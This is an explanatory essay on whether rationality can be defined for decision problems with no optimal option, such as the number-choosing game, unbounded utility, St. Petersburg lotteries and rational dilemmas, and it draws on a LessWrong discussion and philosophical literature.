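# Should rationality be defined only for decision problems that have an optimal solution?

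## When does a decision problem have no best option?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm, a computer program or an idealised reasoner, should choose between actions. In most versions of the theory, the agent should work out which action is best, given what it wants and believes, and take it. By a common definition, an agent is perfectly rational if it always takes the best action available.

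In some decision problems, no option is best because for every option there is a better one. If rationality means choosing the best option, an agent facing such a problem cannot be rational. Some writers conclude that perfect rationality is impossible. Others would change the definition, or apply it only to problems that have a best option. A problem can lack a best option for several quite different reasons, and which reply is right depends partly on the reason.

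### Options, preferences and utility

A decision problem consists of the set of options an agent can choose and a ranking of those options by preference. One relation, "at least as good as", is enough to define the ranking. Option x is better than option y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. The two are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is.

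When the ranking is orderly enough, a theorist can represent it with numbers called utilities. An outcome's utility represents how strongly the agent prefers that outcome. It is not a resource that the agent saves or spends.

Agents often do not know which outcome an option will bring. The usual method in such cases is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the products. The sum is the option's expected utility, and the standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. The textbook chapter *Expected Utilities* gives the example of someone with a rash who can buy a cream or do nothing. With the cream, the weighted values for the rash improving and persisting are −17 and −18, so the expected utility is −35. Without it, the weighted values are 0 and −50, so the expected utility is −50. The cream has the higher expected utility, so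 the patient should use it.

### Optimal and undominated

"Best" can mean optimal or, more loosely, undominated. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option. An option is undominated if no available option is better. (Economists call such an option "maximal", which is easily confused with "maximum".) Every optimal option is undominated, but some undominated options are not optimal.

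The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, illustrates the difference between an undominated option and an optimal one with a man named Ashraf, who learns that terrorists plan both to destroy the historic city of Nineveh, killing nobody, and to murder a thousand people somewhere else. He can stop only one of these attacks. He can save the city (x), save the thousand people (y), or allow something worse than either attack, such as the destruction of the whole of Iraq (z). After reasoning as far as he can, Ashraf finds that x is not at least as good as y, and that y is not at least as good as x. Both are better than z, so he can still sensibly rule out z. Both x and y are undominated, because no option is better than either of them, but neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other.

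Incomparability differs from a tie because a small improvement to one option breaks a tie but can leave incomparable options unranked. Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* considers an agent who cannot rank saving a life against winning a sum of money, where a larger sum is better than a smaller one. If the life and the smaller sum were equally good, the larger sum would be better than the life. But the agent cannot rank the life against the larger sum either.

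When every option has a numerical utility, any two options can be compared, so the optimal options are the same as the undominated ones. An optimal option exists if the utilities have a maximum, a greatest value that some option yields. The supremum is the least number that no option's utility exceeds. If some option attains the supremum, it is the maximum and that option is optimal. There is no optimal option if no option attains the supremum, or if the utilities grow without limit and so have no finite supremum.

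### Naming a number

*The Number Choosing Game* (casebash, 2016), a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, describes one of the simplest problems with no best option. You name any finite number, you receive that much utility, and the game ends. Whatever number x you name, x + 1 would have been better, so every option is dominated and none is optimal. The players are imaginary beings who can name a number of any length without time or effort, which removes the obvious reason to stop somewhere.

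Some readers objected that nobody could use so much utility. Richard Kennaway, commenting on casebash's post, replied that they had mistaken utility for a kind of currency. If naming a trillion and one brings more utility than naming a trillion, the agent prefers the outcome of naming the larger number, and there is no further question of what the extra unit is for.

A better objection is that the problem comes from the unlimited utility scale. Unbounded utilities also cause trouble elsewhere. The classic example is the St. Petersburg game, in which a player wins $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that each possibility adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, then ¼ × 4, then ⅛ × 8), so the sum has no finite limit. A player of the number-choosing game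 could use the same coin flips to choose whether to name 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of 2. This plan has infinite expected utility, but it is still not a best option, because a player who added 1 to whatever number the coin picked would do better however the coin fell. The second plan's expected utility is also infinite, so comparing expected utilities does not show that it is better.

To meet the objection, casebash changed the rules. In the second version you may name any number below 100, but not 100 itself. Utility is now bounded, and every lottery over the permitted numbers has an expected utility below 100. There is still no best option, because for any permitted x, the number halfway between x and 100 is also permitted and is larger. If you name 99, for example, you could have named 99.5. The supremum is 100, and no option attains it. A problem can therefore lack a best option even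 when utility is bounded, though unbounded utility does make the problem worse. Someone who names 99 in the second version could have gained less than one more unit of utility by naming another number, whereas in the original game there is no limit to how much more any player could have gained.

### Flipping a coin

A third game involves chance. You begin with 100 utility and may flip a fair coin as many times as you like. Each heads triples your utility, but you lose everything if the coin ever lands tails. Nothing is left to decide after tails, so a plan is just the number of flips, n, that you will make unless tails comes up first.

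The chance of n heads in a row is (½)ⁿ, and the utility after them is 100 × 3ⁿ. The expected utility of the plan is therefore

100 × 3ⁿ × (½)ⁿ = 100 × 1.5ⁿ.

The expected utility is 150 for one flip, 225 for two, and about 5,767 for ten. An agent that plans ten flips has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending with 5,904,900 and otherwise ends with nothing. Each further flip multiplies the expected utility by 1.5, so a plan for n + 1 flips always beats a plan for n.

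Flipping for ever is not the best option either. An endless run of heads has probability zero, so an agent that never stops is practically certain to lose everything, and it never collects any winnings. One commenter on casebash's post defended the corresponding plan in the number game, which is to speak digits for ever, by arguing that time never runs out, so there is no moment at which the speaker has lost. Another commenter, Slider, answered that under the rules the speaker is paid only after stopping. That answer seems right. If options are ranked by what they yield, speaking for ever ranks below naming any positive number because it yields nothing, even though there is no moment at which it fails.

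Philosophers knew of decision problems with no best option well before 2016. In 1983 John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever, and asked when one should drink it. Whatever day one chooses, waiting longer would have been better, but never drinking the wine wastes it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the example.

*Sequential decision theory* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a harsher version in which no strategy is optimal. In the nth round a gambler stakes $1 for a chance of 0.01/2ⁿ at winning $100 × 2ⁿ⁺¹. The expected winnings are $2 a round, so after n rounds the expected profit is n dollars. But the chance of ever winning is at most 1 in 100, and a gambler who plays forever without winning loses $1 a round without limit. The notes also mention a more ordinary case, in which a statistician collects free observations and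 must stop at some point to reach a verdict. In general no stopping rule is optimal, since one more free observation may always help.

### What guarantees a best option

When there are finitely many options, a best one exists under mild conditions. It is enough that the agent's ranking is complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. The agent can then go through the options one at a time, always keeping the better of the current favourite and the new option. This process ends, and transitivity ensures that the last option kept is at least as good as every option discarded. Tao puts the contrast in numerical terms in *Compactness and Compactification*, noting that every real-valued function on a finite set attains a maximum, while some functions on infinite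 sets do not. The number-choosing game would therefore have a best option if it were capped at a million.

A finite problem can therefore lack an optimum only if its ranking is defective. In *Optimization and Beyond*, Jitendranath (2024) draws on a result of Sen's to identify two possible defects. The ranking may be incomplete, as Ashraf's is, or it may contain a cycle, in which the agent holds *a* to be better than *b*, *b* better than *c*, and *c* better than *a*. Every pair is then ranked, but each option is worse than another, so none of the three is even undominated.

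For infinitely many options, the standard guarantee that a best one exists is the extreme value theorem: a continuous function on a compact set attains a maximum. Utility is continuous if it does not jump, so that options very close to each other have utilities very close to each other. A set of ordinary numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, according to Brilliant's *Compact Space*. A bounded set lies entirely between two fixed numbers, and a closed set contains every point that its members get arbitrarily close to. The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 get arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 but include neither, so they do not form a compact set. Adding the two endpoints, as Scientific American's *What Does Compactness Really Mean?* does, makes the set compact.

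In both number games, utility is continuous because it equals the number named, so the lack of a best option is due to the set of options. That set is unbounded in the original game. In the below-100 version, it is bounded but not closed, because the options get arbitrarily close to 100 but the rules exclude it. If the rules allowed 100, naming it would be optimal.

The coin game, as first described, also has an unbounded set of plans. Adding "flip for ever" as an option, the limit of ever longer plans, makes the set compact in the mathematical sense. But expected utility is then discontinuous, because it grows without bound as n increases and is zero for the plan of flipping for ever. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this discontinuity at infinity, where a sequence of choices that each look reasonable converges on a choice whose utility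 is far below what the sequence was approaching. EverBetter Wine has the same discontinuity.

These conditions guarantee an optimum, but a problem can violate them and still have one. An exercise in Ferguson's *Optimal Stopping and Applications* concerns a burglar who may commit as many burglaries as he likes but loses everything the first time he is caught. Suppose the average haul is 100 and the chance of capture on each job is 1 in 10. One more burglary turns a fortune of f into an expected 0.9 × (f + 100), which is more than f only while f is below 900, so he should retire when he reaches 900. In the coin game, where gains multiply instead of adding up, one more flip turns f into an expected 1.5f at every level of f, so there is no such threshold and no best plan.

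### The ways an optimum can fail

The examples so far cover four ways a problem can lack an optimal option. A fifth arises when choosing an option changes how it compares with the others, so that an option looks best only until the agent supposes it has chosen that option.

| What goes wrong | Example | Is any option undominated? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility has no upper bound | Name any finite number; the coin game | No |
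| Utility has an upper bound that no option attains | Name any number below 100 | No |
| The leading options are incomparable | Save the city or save the thousand people | Yes, both |
| Preferences run in a cycle | a over b, b over c, c over a | No |
| Options undermine themselves | Each option looks worse than another once the agent supposes it has chosen it | It depends on which choice the agent supposes it has made |

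The right-hand column matters to anyone who wants to define rationality by a weaker standard than optimality. Ashraf can meet a standard that requires only an undominated option, but the player of either number game can't.

Mathematicians who work on optimisation find the first two rows unremarkable. The textbook appendix *Optimization Problems* illustrates both with problems that minimise a quantity over the positive numbers x. As x grows, 1/x gets as close to 0 as one likes but never reaches it, while −log x falls without limit. Neither problem has an optimal point, and mathematicians record that as the answer.

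### Problems that have a best option after all

An agent may be unable to tell which option is best even when one exists. Sen retells the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better. One was very likely larger, and more information would have let the donkey choose. In the number-choosing game, by contrast, the player already knows everything about every option, so more information would not help.

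A decision problem can have a best option that is hard to calculate. In one example, you watch a fair coin being tossed and stop whenever you like, with a reward equal to the proportion of heads so far. If the first toss is heads, you should stop at once, because no reward can exceed 1. If it is tails, the best time to stop is far from obvious. In 1965 Chow and Robbins found a rule with an expected reward above 0.79, and the web page *Coin Stopping* describes an algorithm that puts the best attainable value at about 0.792954. A best rule does exist for this problem. Rewards never exceed 1, and never stopping gives a reward of ½, which is the limit of the proportion of heads, so the reward does not suddenly drop at infinity as it does in the coin game.

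A decision problem with several best options still has an optimal solution. If two options share the highest expected utility, each is at least as good as every other option, so both are optimal. An agent that takes either one is rational by the usual definition.

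## Does a missing best option show that no agent can be perfectly rational?

In January 2016 casebash used the number-choosing game to argue that no agent can be perfectly rational. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A perfectly rational agent would maximise its utility in every possible decision problem.
2. In some possible decision problem, no option maximises utility.
3. So no possible agent is perfectly rational.

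The conclusion follows from the two premises. The first premise comes from the common definition of perfect rationality, which casebash based on Wikipedia's and called contentious. The number-choosing game and similar problems support the second.

The conclusion is narrower than it may seem, because an agent that never meets a problem like the number-choosing game could still take the best option in every problem it does meet. casebash made no claim about the real world. The argument needs the word "possible" in its first premise because it requires a perfectly rational agent to choose perfectly in any problem, including imaginary ones. That is a reasonable requirement for perfection, since a chess player who has never lost but has only played beginners may still not be perfect.

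### Whoever names a larger number does better

One commenter, gjm, accepted that no agent can always take the optimal action but saw no reason to define rationality as always doing so. The commenter noted that people can still call one action more rational than another even when no action is the most rational.

casebash agreed about the comparison and built a second argument on it. Suppose two agents behave alike in every situation except the number-choosing game, where one names x and the other names x + 1. The second agent does better, so it is more rational. But a perfectly rational agent would be at least as rational as any other. Since someone can always outdo any given player in this way, there is an endless series of more and more rational agents, and no agent stands at the top of it. (Philosophers of religion know a parallel argument about a perfect creator who has no best world to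 make.)

This version does not define rationality as maximising, so changing that definition is not enough to answer it. It does assume that whoever gets more utility from the same options is more rational. Another commenter, kithpendragon, denied this. Every player needs a stopping rule when utility has no ceiling, and kithpendragon thought no such rule made its user more rational than another. casebash asked whether an agent that settled for 1 could then be perfectly rational, and kithpendragon replied that it might be. That is hard to accept of an agent that prefers 2 to 1, knows it could have 2, and would give up nothing to get it.

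But an agent can do better without having reasoned better. If two players let the same random device choose their numbers, and one gets 12 while the other gets 5, neither was more rational. The comparative argument works only for players who choose deliberately and know what each number would get them. The players in casebash's game do know this.

### Does the definition beg the question?

The commenter dxu compared the argument to the puzzle about an unstoppable force and an immovable object. The two cannot exist in the same universe, because each rules out the other by definition. Likewise, dxu said, a universe with no maximum utility cannot contain a utility maximiser. By equating rationality with maximising utility, casebash had assumed the argument's conclusion.

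The conclusion follows almost immediately from the definition, but that is a fault only if people would reject the definition unless they already accepted the conclusion. Many people accept the definition without noticing what it implies. casebash guessed, without a survey, that at least a fifth of LessWrong's members would say that perfect theoretical rationality exists, and several commenters kept looking for a winning strategy. The number-choosing game also differs from the puzzle of the force and the object, to which it has been compared. One can resolve that puzzle by giving up either the force or the object, but the game is harder to give up because its rules are consistent and require only that there is no largest number.

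James Miller proposed a shorter argument for the same conclusion, in which an agent must pick the letter with the highest value in a universe where the values of A, B and C form a cycle. casebash answered that such a universe would need different laws of logic. That is right if the values are numbers. Preferences can form a cycle without breaking any law of logic, but a critic can then blame the agent's failure on its preferences. This objection doesn't apply to the number-choosing game, because the player can rank any two options consistently. The game therefore supports the second premise better than a cycle would.

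Commenters also objected to the second premise. One of them, hairyfigment, argued that unlimited utilities conflict with the axioms from which theorists usually derive utility. casebash replied by pointing to the version in which utilities stay below 100, where this objection does not apply. Others objected that no physical being could play either game, but that is a separate question from whether the argument is sound.

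### Is it a defect to fail at an impossible task?

Viliam, another commenter, would accept the conclusion if "perfect rationality" meant being able to solve problems that have no solution. Nobody can do that, and being unable to do it doesn't make an agent worse.

casebash denied that the game was impossible in this sense. Asking someone to make a word out of the letters Q and K is asking for something that no one can do. In the number-choosing game, whatever score a player gets, some other player gets a higher one, and nothing stopped the first player from doing the same. Viliam answered that the demand was still impossible to meet, since it was a demand to name a finite number when one could not have named a higher one.

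Viliam and casebash are both right, but about different things. A player who names 7 could have avoided that particular shortfall by naming 8, but every player must fall short of some number. Viliam agreed when casebash dropped the word "rational" and claimed instead that no agent maximises utility in this game. They had disagreed only about whether such a shortfall counts against a player's rationality.

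### Reporting that the problem has no solution

Vaniver compared the number-choosing game to problems in linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity such as a factory's profit within limits such as the supply of labour and materials, where linear expressions describe both the quantity and the limits. A program that solves such problems may find that no option satisfies all the limits, find the optimal value, or find that the quantity can grow for ever and report the problem as unbounded. Vaniver argued that a standard of perfect rationality that cannot handle unbounded problems cannot handle something as simple as linear programming, and that the right response to the game is to mark it as unsolvable, say why, and move on.

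casebash replied that the game is itself a linear program (maximise x, where x is greater than 0), so Vaniver had restated the difficulty in other terms. The comparison fits the original game better than the version below 100. Linear programs use limits such as "x is at most 100", which allow x to equal 100, and under limits of that kind a problem that has permitted options and is not unbounded always has an optimum. A solver for linear programs therefore never has to report a supremum that no option attains. But a mathematician can report that as easily as unboundedness, so Vaniver's general point holds for both games.

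Silver_Swift argued that a perfectly rational agent can see that the problem has no optimal solution, but it still has to pick a number. Richard Kennaway disagreed, saying that nobody has to pick anything because the situation is not real. He compared the puzzle to asking whether God can make a weight too heavy for God to lift. That comparison seems unfair, because the description of the weight may contradict itself, whereas the game has consistent rules and every move in it has a definite result.

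casebash separated two questions. If someone asks a perfectly rational agent whether the problem has a solution, the agent can correctly answer no. If someone asks it what to do, it is stuck, and so finds out that it is not perfect.

This seems the better view, because a solver can stop at "unbounded" and leave a person to decide what to do about it. The player has nobody to pass the decision to, and saying nothing is one of the player's options. In a question sent to AskPhilosophers, your aunt gives you a cheque that you may fill in for any finite sum. It will always clear, and each extra dollar is worth something to you. No sum is the best one to write, but if you leave the cheque on your dresser for that reason, you have done worse than someone who cashed it for $1.

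In another proposal from the thread, jimrandomh would let the agent answer with an endless list of better and better decisions. The list would count as optimal if it contained, for every possible decision, one at least as good. The list 1, 2, 3 and so on passes this test. But like the solver's report, it answers a different problem, because the game rewards a single number and the list does not pick one.

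### The strict standard

The person who wrote to AskPhilosophers concluded that your choice is irrational whatever sum you write on the cheque, and also if you leave it blank. This follows from the strict standard, the view that a choice is rational only if no better option was available, even when every option has a better one. Someone who holds this view accepts casebash's conclusion and adds that the player faces a rational dilemma, in which every available choice is irrational.

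Cubitt (1993), in *On the Possibility of Rational Dilemmas*, calls it a "feasibility dilemma" when an agent cannot satisfy all the requirements of rationality, and compares conceptions of rationality that allow such dilemmas with conceptions that exclude them. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) argues that a person is in a genuine moral dilemma only if every option really is wrong. A person who does not know what is right, and perhaps cannot know, risks doing wrong whatever he does, but that alone does not put him in a dilemma. If the strict standard is correct, the number-choosing game meets the corresponding condition for rationality, because every option is irrational even though the player knows exactly what each one would bring.

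Some philosophers think that rational dilemmas occur. The logician Graham Priest has argued for them from Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that certainly contains a smaller sum. A reliable predictor has already put money in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. One line of reasoning favours taking the closed box alone and another favours taking both. Christensen (2021), in *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, mentions Priest's case and also the proposition "I reject this proposition", which is true if you reject it and false if you don't, so you either reject a truth or fail to reject a falsehood. Christensen concentrates on less paradoxical cases in which principles about what to believe seem to conflict. Hughes (2020), in *Who's Afraid Of Epistemic Dilemmas?*, examines several reasons for admitting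 such dilemmas only as a last resort and finds none of them compelling.

These writers give the strict standard some support by making it harder to dismiss a theory merely because it leads to dilemmas. But most of their cases differ from the number-choosing game. In Newcomb's problem two principles conflict, so one might escape the dilemma by showing that one of them is mistaken. The dilemma in the number-choosing game arises from a single principle, that one should not take an option when a better one is available. Escaping it requires changing that principle or limiting where it applies.

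If we accept the dilemma, the strict standard can't help us choose when there is no best option. In *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, Muñoz discusses a "Deontic Dial" that you can set to any number from 0 to 1. Leaving it at 0 or 1 leads to disaster. Anywhere in between, a higher setting brings better results, so there is no best one. Muñoz points out that the rule "pick the best option" doesn't even rule out 0 and 1 here. The strict standard does forbid them, but it also forbids 0.9 and every other setting, so it doesn't help anyone decide where to set the dial. A defender can add that 0.9 is far less irrational than 0 or 1. That is surely true, but the guidance then comes entirely from comparing the settings, not from calling them all irrational.

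Michael Slote (1985) attacks the principle itself in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*. He considers fairy tales in which a hero with a single wish asks for a pot of gold, or for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. The hero could have asked for more, and he may know that more would make him better off. Yet readers do not usually think him irrational, and the tales, though full of moralising about human folly, usually contain no criticism of him. One objection is that he may be seeking the best for himself after all, because he fears offending whoever grants the wish or being corrupted by great wealth. Slote agrees that this is sometimes so but sees no reason to think it always is. His later book *Beyond Optimizing* challenges the idea that rational choice means seeking the best.

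The hero's position differs somewhat from that of a player in the number-choosing game. Slote measures the wish by how well off it would make the hero, not by how strongly the hero prefers it. If the hero doesn't want more than a comfortable income, a larger sum has no more utility for him, and his choice was optimal. The player, however, is defined as preferring more. Another of Slote's remarks applies more directly. People who can wish for any sum, but do not know how much good each further sum would do them, can hardly pick one that counts as the best. Unless they may simply wish for their own greatest well-being, the strict standard would make every wish for money irrational, which Slote takes as a reason to doubt the standard.

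### Does "ought" imply "can"?

According to a widely held principle, an agent ought to do something only if it can. This principle seems to refute the strict standard, on which rationality requires you to choose an option that no other available option beats. You cannot do this in the number-choosing game, so by this principle you are not required to, and you break no requirement when you name 7.

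A defender of the strict standard can answer by replacing the single requirement with many. One rules out naming 1, because 2 is better, another rules out naming 2, because 3 is better, and so on for every number. You can obey any finite collection of these prohibitions by naming a number larger than all the numbers they rule out. You cannot obey all of them if you must also name a number, but you can meet each requirement on its own, as the principle demands.

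To restore the objection, a critic has to assume that if you ought to do each of several things, you ought to do all of them together. There is reason to doubt this when infinitely many things are involved. In *A paradox for supertask decision makers*, Bacon (2011) argues that an agent facing an infinite sequence of decisions can be required to act in a certain way at each point without being required to do so at all the points together, because that would be impossible. If he is right, separate requirements not to name 1, not to name 2, and so on do not imply a requirement to name no number at all.

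So the strict standard can be reconciled with the principle that "ought" implies "can", but it still implies that the player will break some requirement whatever happens. A critic who finds that absurd is relying on a stronger principle, that an agent can always satisfy all the requirements of rationality at once. That amounts to denying that feasibility dilemmas exist, so the critic cannot use it as a neutral premise against someone who thinks they do.

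The two-premise argument is safe from the objection for a simpler reason. It contains no claim about what anyone ought to do. When a commenter complained that the same reasoning would rule out a perfect cartographer and a perfect shot-putter, casebash accepted that result and said that nothing in the game deserves to be called perfection, even if perfection is unfair to demand. A map can always be a little more accurate, but a cartographer doesn't neglect a duty just by making an imperfect map. In the same way, an agent can fall short of perfect rationality without doing anything it ought not to do.

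### Criticism and blame

An option is open to criticism if a better one was available. Blaming the agent means saying it was at fault for choosing that option. The two usually go together, but in problems with no best option, an agent can choose an option that is open to criticism and still not be at fault.

Muñoz mentions a case of Christoph Fehige's in which John can name any whole number and so save that many people from starvation. If John says "a million", a critic can truthfully reply that he could have fed one person more. People who choose less than the best often have an excuse, such as not knowing about the best option or reasonably but mistakenly thinking that they are choosing it. Tucker studies choices where neither excuse applies. John has neither excuse, since he knows that a larger number would feed more people. But the critic could have made the same complaint about any number,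 so it does not show that John did anything wrong.

It would be different if John said "three", or said nothing. A critic could then hold him to a standard he could easily have met, such as feeding a thousand people. Blame needs a standard that the person could have met, and nobody can meet the strict standard in a problem with no best option. It is hard to say which attainable standard should replace it. casebash thought there was no objective line between rational and irrational choices in the number-choosing game. Someone who names 2 looks foolish, but someone who names a billion could also have had vastly more for no more effort.

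The strict standard is therefore consistent, but in these problems an agent can be "irrational" by that standard without making a mistake that a better reasoner would have avoided. Those who want the word to mean more have three other responses. Restriction, which Silver_Swift reluctantly suggested in the thread, defines rationality only for problems that have an optimal option. Redefinition keeps the other problems in but lowers the ideal to something an agent can reach, such as an option that is good enough. The third response, which casebash also considered, is to drop the word "rational" and talk only about how much utility each choice brings.

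## Can these problems be dismissed because real agents are finite?

Nobody can name arbitrarily long numbers without tiring, running out of paper or dying. If only imaginary beings face problems with no best option, a theory of rationality for real agents can keep its definition and treat such problems as curiosities. Some who argue this say that a finite agent has finitely many options, others that thinking and speaking take time and effort, and others that no reasonable agent's utility can grow without limit.

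### Finitely many options

In a comment on casebash's post, jimrandomh pointed out that the difficulty goes away if agents' answers, or the strategies they follow, have a maximum length. If a player of the number-choosing game can write at most three digits, there are finitely many possible answers, and the best is 999. In the version where the number must be below 100, a player who can write only two decimal places should name 99.99, since they can't write a better answer such as 99.995.

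This weakens both of casebash's arguments. In the comparative argument, two players choose from the same options, and whoever names the larger number is more rational. A player with room for four digits can beat one with room for three, but they have different options, and 999 is the best the second player could do. The two-premise argument requires a possible problem in which no option maximises utility. If an agent has finitely many options in every situation it could be in, and can rank them consistently, it never faces such a problem, so it could be perfectly rational even though a being with unlimited powers could not.

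The best answer depends on the notation, however. With exponents, a player can turn three nines into 9 to the power 9⁹, which has more than 369 million digits. A player who may write a computer program that prints a number can name a far larger one. There are finitely many programs of any given length, so among those that eventually stop, one prints the largest number. Mathematicians call the largest values of this kind Busy Beaver numbers and have proved that no algorithm computes them all. A limit on length therefore guarantees that a best answer exists, but not that the player can find it.

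That raises the question of what an agent's options are. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, imagines a hiker, Jane, who reaches a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be best, but the water is fast and mid-thigh deep, and she seriously doubts she can get across. Hedden denies that she ought to ford it. He holds that an option must be something the agent can do and believes she can do, and that two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He concludes that an agent's options are the decisions she can make now. Jane can decide to try to ford the creek, and the expected utility of that decision accounts for the chance that the water sweeps her away.

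By this account, someone who knows he could never finish reciting a trillion digits may not have the option of naming a number that long. Hedden discusses Michael Bratman's theory that you cannot decide to do something if you believe the decision would have no effect. But the account does not itself make the number of options finite. That also depends on the limits of minds like ours. An imaginary being with an unlimited mind could decide on any number, and would have infinitely many options by Hedden's definition too.

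### Armstrong's deal with God

Stuart Armstrong gave the most developed version of the finite-options argument in *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* (2013), three years before casebash's post. In his example, God offers you a day in Hell now in return for two days in Heaven later, after which you spend eternity in Purgatory, midway between the two. You accept, and when the day ends God makes the same offer, which is just as good as before. If you accept every time, you stay in Hell forever.

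Armstrong assumes naturalism, meaning that the laws of nature govern your decisions. If you spend an hour thinking, you can consider only finitely many options: refuse the deal, pick a number N and leave on day N, accept today's offer and hope that something turns up, think for another hour, and so on. Each has an expected utility, which depends on what you believe about your own later behaviour. If you have perfect discipline, picking a large N may have a very high expected utility. If you know that you always repeat yesterday's choice, anything except refusing at once condemns you to Hell for ever. You no longer need to compare infinitely many departure days, because your choice now determines which day you will leave, or at least how likely each day is.

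Armstrong's agent escapes because it predicts what it will do later and values today's options accordingly. A short list of options is not enough, since the original deal offers only two a day, accept or leave, and that did not prevent the disaster. The list also always includes "think some more". Armstrong concedes that this option would nearly always win if you deliberated one second at a time, and he treats the length of the interval as a matter of convenience.

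Armstrong concludes that one of the policies your mind could carry out would bring you the most utility, though you probably won't find it. He advises estimating the largest whole number you can compute and store, and enduring Hell for that many days. An agent with more memory can last longer, so there is an endless series of agents, each with its own maximum. Armstrong accepts that the problem would have no solution for God, who has no such maximum, or for any being able to compute what ordinary computers cannot. Andreas Giger, a commenter, thought that appealing to limits on storage and computing power only avoided the real problem, which is that one cannot maximise utility where there is no maximum.

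Another commenter, Wei Dai, described a procedure that a very simple agent with almost no memory can follow, provided someone keeps supplying paper. The agent writes a 1, then flips a fair coin, adding a 0 for each heads, and hands over the paper at the first tails. As in the St. Petersburg game, the expected payoff is infinite. Even a finite list of plans may therefore include several that expected utility cannot rank. In a follow-up post, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, casebash makes the safer claim that a perfectly rational agent can exist if there are finitely many options and each has a measurable, finite utility.

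### Time and effort

Deciding can itself have bad consequences. Hedden describes someone who would like to stay home from church but believes that God punishes people who decide to skip it and spares those who oversleep. Deciding to stay home is a bad option for this person, even though staying home might be pleasant. Naming a long number also has a drawback, because it takes time. casebash accepted that in our universe the game has a best option, which balances the reward against the time spent speaking and the risk of dying before finishing the number, in which case the player gets nothing.

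In the version where the number must be below 100, a small penalty for each decimal place is enough to give the player a best choice. Suppose each decimal place lowers utility by 0.001. Going from 99 to 99.9 gains 0.9, the next nine gains 0.09 and the one after that gains 0.009, all more than the penalty. A fourth nine would gain only 0.0009, so the player should stop at 99.999.

In the original game, a fixed penalty of this kind for each digit does not create a best answer, because each extra nine multiplies the reward by about ten. A steady risk of death is not enough either. If the player has a 1 in 10 chance of dying during each digit, one more digit still multiplies the expected reward by about nine. A best answer exists in our universe mainly because a human life has a maximum length, which limits the number of digits. So for the original game, the argument from penalties reduces to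 the argument from finite options.

Both casebash and Armstrong also wrote their examples so that naming a number causes no net loss of utility. casebash imagines a device that gives players exactly as much utility as they lose by speaking, and in Armstrong's version a being called Omega restores whatever you lose in choosing your number. One of Armstrong's readers objected that this comes close to bringing in unbounded utility indirectly, because a number may take any length of time to say, so there is no limit to what Omega may have to restore. The reader thought it better to assume that choosing takes away no utility in the first place, as in the original number-choosing game.

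Someone else complained that casebash had removed every reason to stop, and so should not be surprised that going on for ever seemed right. This is a fair account of why the puzzle feels strange, since real people stop because stopping later would leave them worse off. But it does not rebut casebash's claim, which was about possible agents.

Limited time also creates a difficulty, because working out when to stop thinking takes more thinking. Armstrong says that how well an agent does depends on its policy for finding policies, and on its policy for finding that policy. There may be a best way for an agent to spend its time, but the agent would have to spend some of that time looking for it.

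### Must utility be bounded?

Several arguments claim that an agent with unbounded utilities is irrational whatever game it plays. One uses Leonard Savage's axioms about preference, from which he derived both probabilities and utilities. As a reader of Armstrong's post noted, anyone who satisfies those axioms has a bounded utility function.

Vann McGee's argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent will accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* presents the proof in McGee's *An airtight Dutch book* (1999) as a compelling but incomplete case for bounded utility. The bets below work on the same principle. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the figures are gains and losses of utility.

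| First heads | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All bets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | 0 | +9 | −10 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 4 | 0 | 0 | +21 | −22 | −1 |

The series continues in the same way. Bet 1 has an expected gain of 1/4 (a half chance of losing 1 and a quarter chance of winning 3), bet 2 has an expected gain of 1/8, bet 3 of 1/16, and so on. Every bet is worth taking, and the expected gains add up to 1/2. But an agent that takes them all loses 1 no matter when the first heads comes up. The trick needs stakes that grow without bound, so it cannot work on an agent whose utilities have an upper limit.

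The argument also needs infinitely many bets. An agent that takes the first three and stops has an expected gain of 7/16, and taking a fourth would raise that to 15/32. No finite number of bets is best, and taking all of them produces a loss, so this problem has the same structure as EverBetter Wine, including the sudden drop at infinity. It seems odd to call an agent irrational for doing badly in a problem of this kind when the question is whether doing badly there is irrational. Assuming that agents are finite doesn't help the argument either, since an agent that can accept only finitely many bets never takes the whole losing set.

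*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) avoids this weakness with a case that involves only a few plans. Lin values money in proportion to its amount and has a ticket for the St. Petersburg game, which to her is worth more than any finite sum. A stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket to a second, independent St. Petersburg game in exchange for hers. The trip to make the swap costs only $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the coin for the stranger's ticket has already landed and that the ticket pays $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever finite sum the stranger's ticket had paid. Staying at home would certainly have been better, and no other plan was sure to beat it, so Lin cannot excuse herself by saying that every plan was bound to be a bad one.

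Lin can lose money even if she foresees all this. In a variant, she will learn what her ticket pays and will then want to trade it, plus $100, for the other ticket. If she predicts this, she will pay $50 to avoid finding out.

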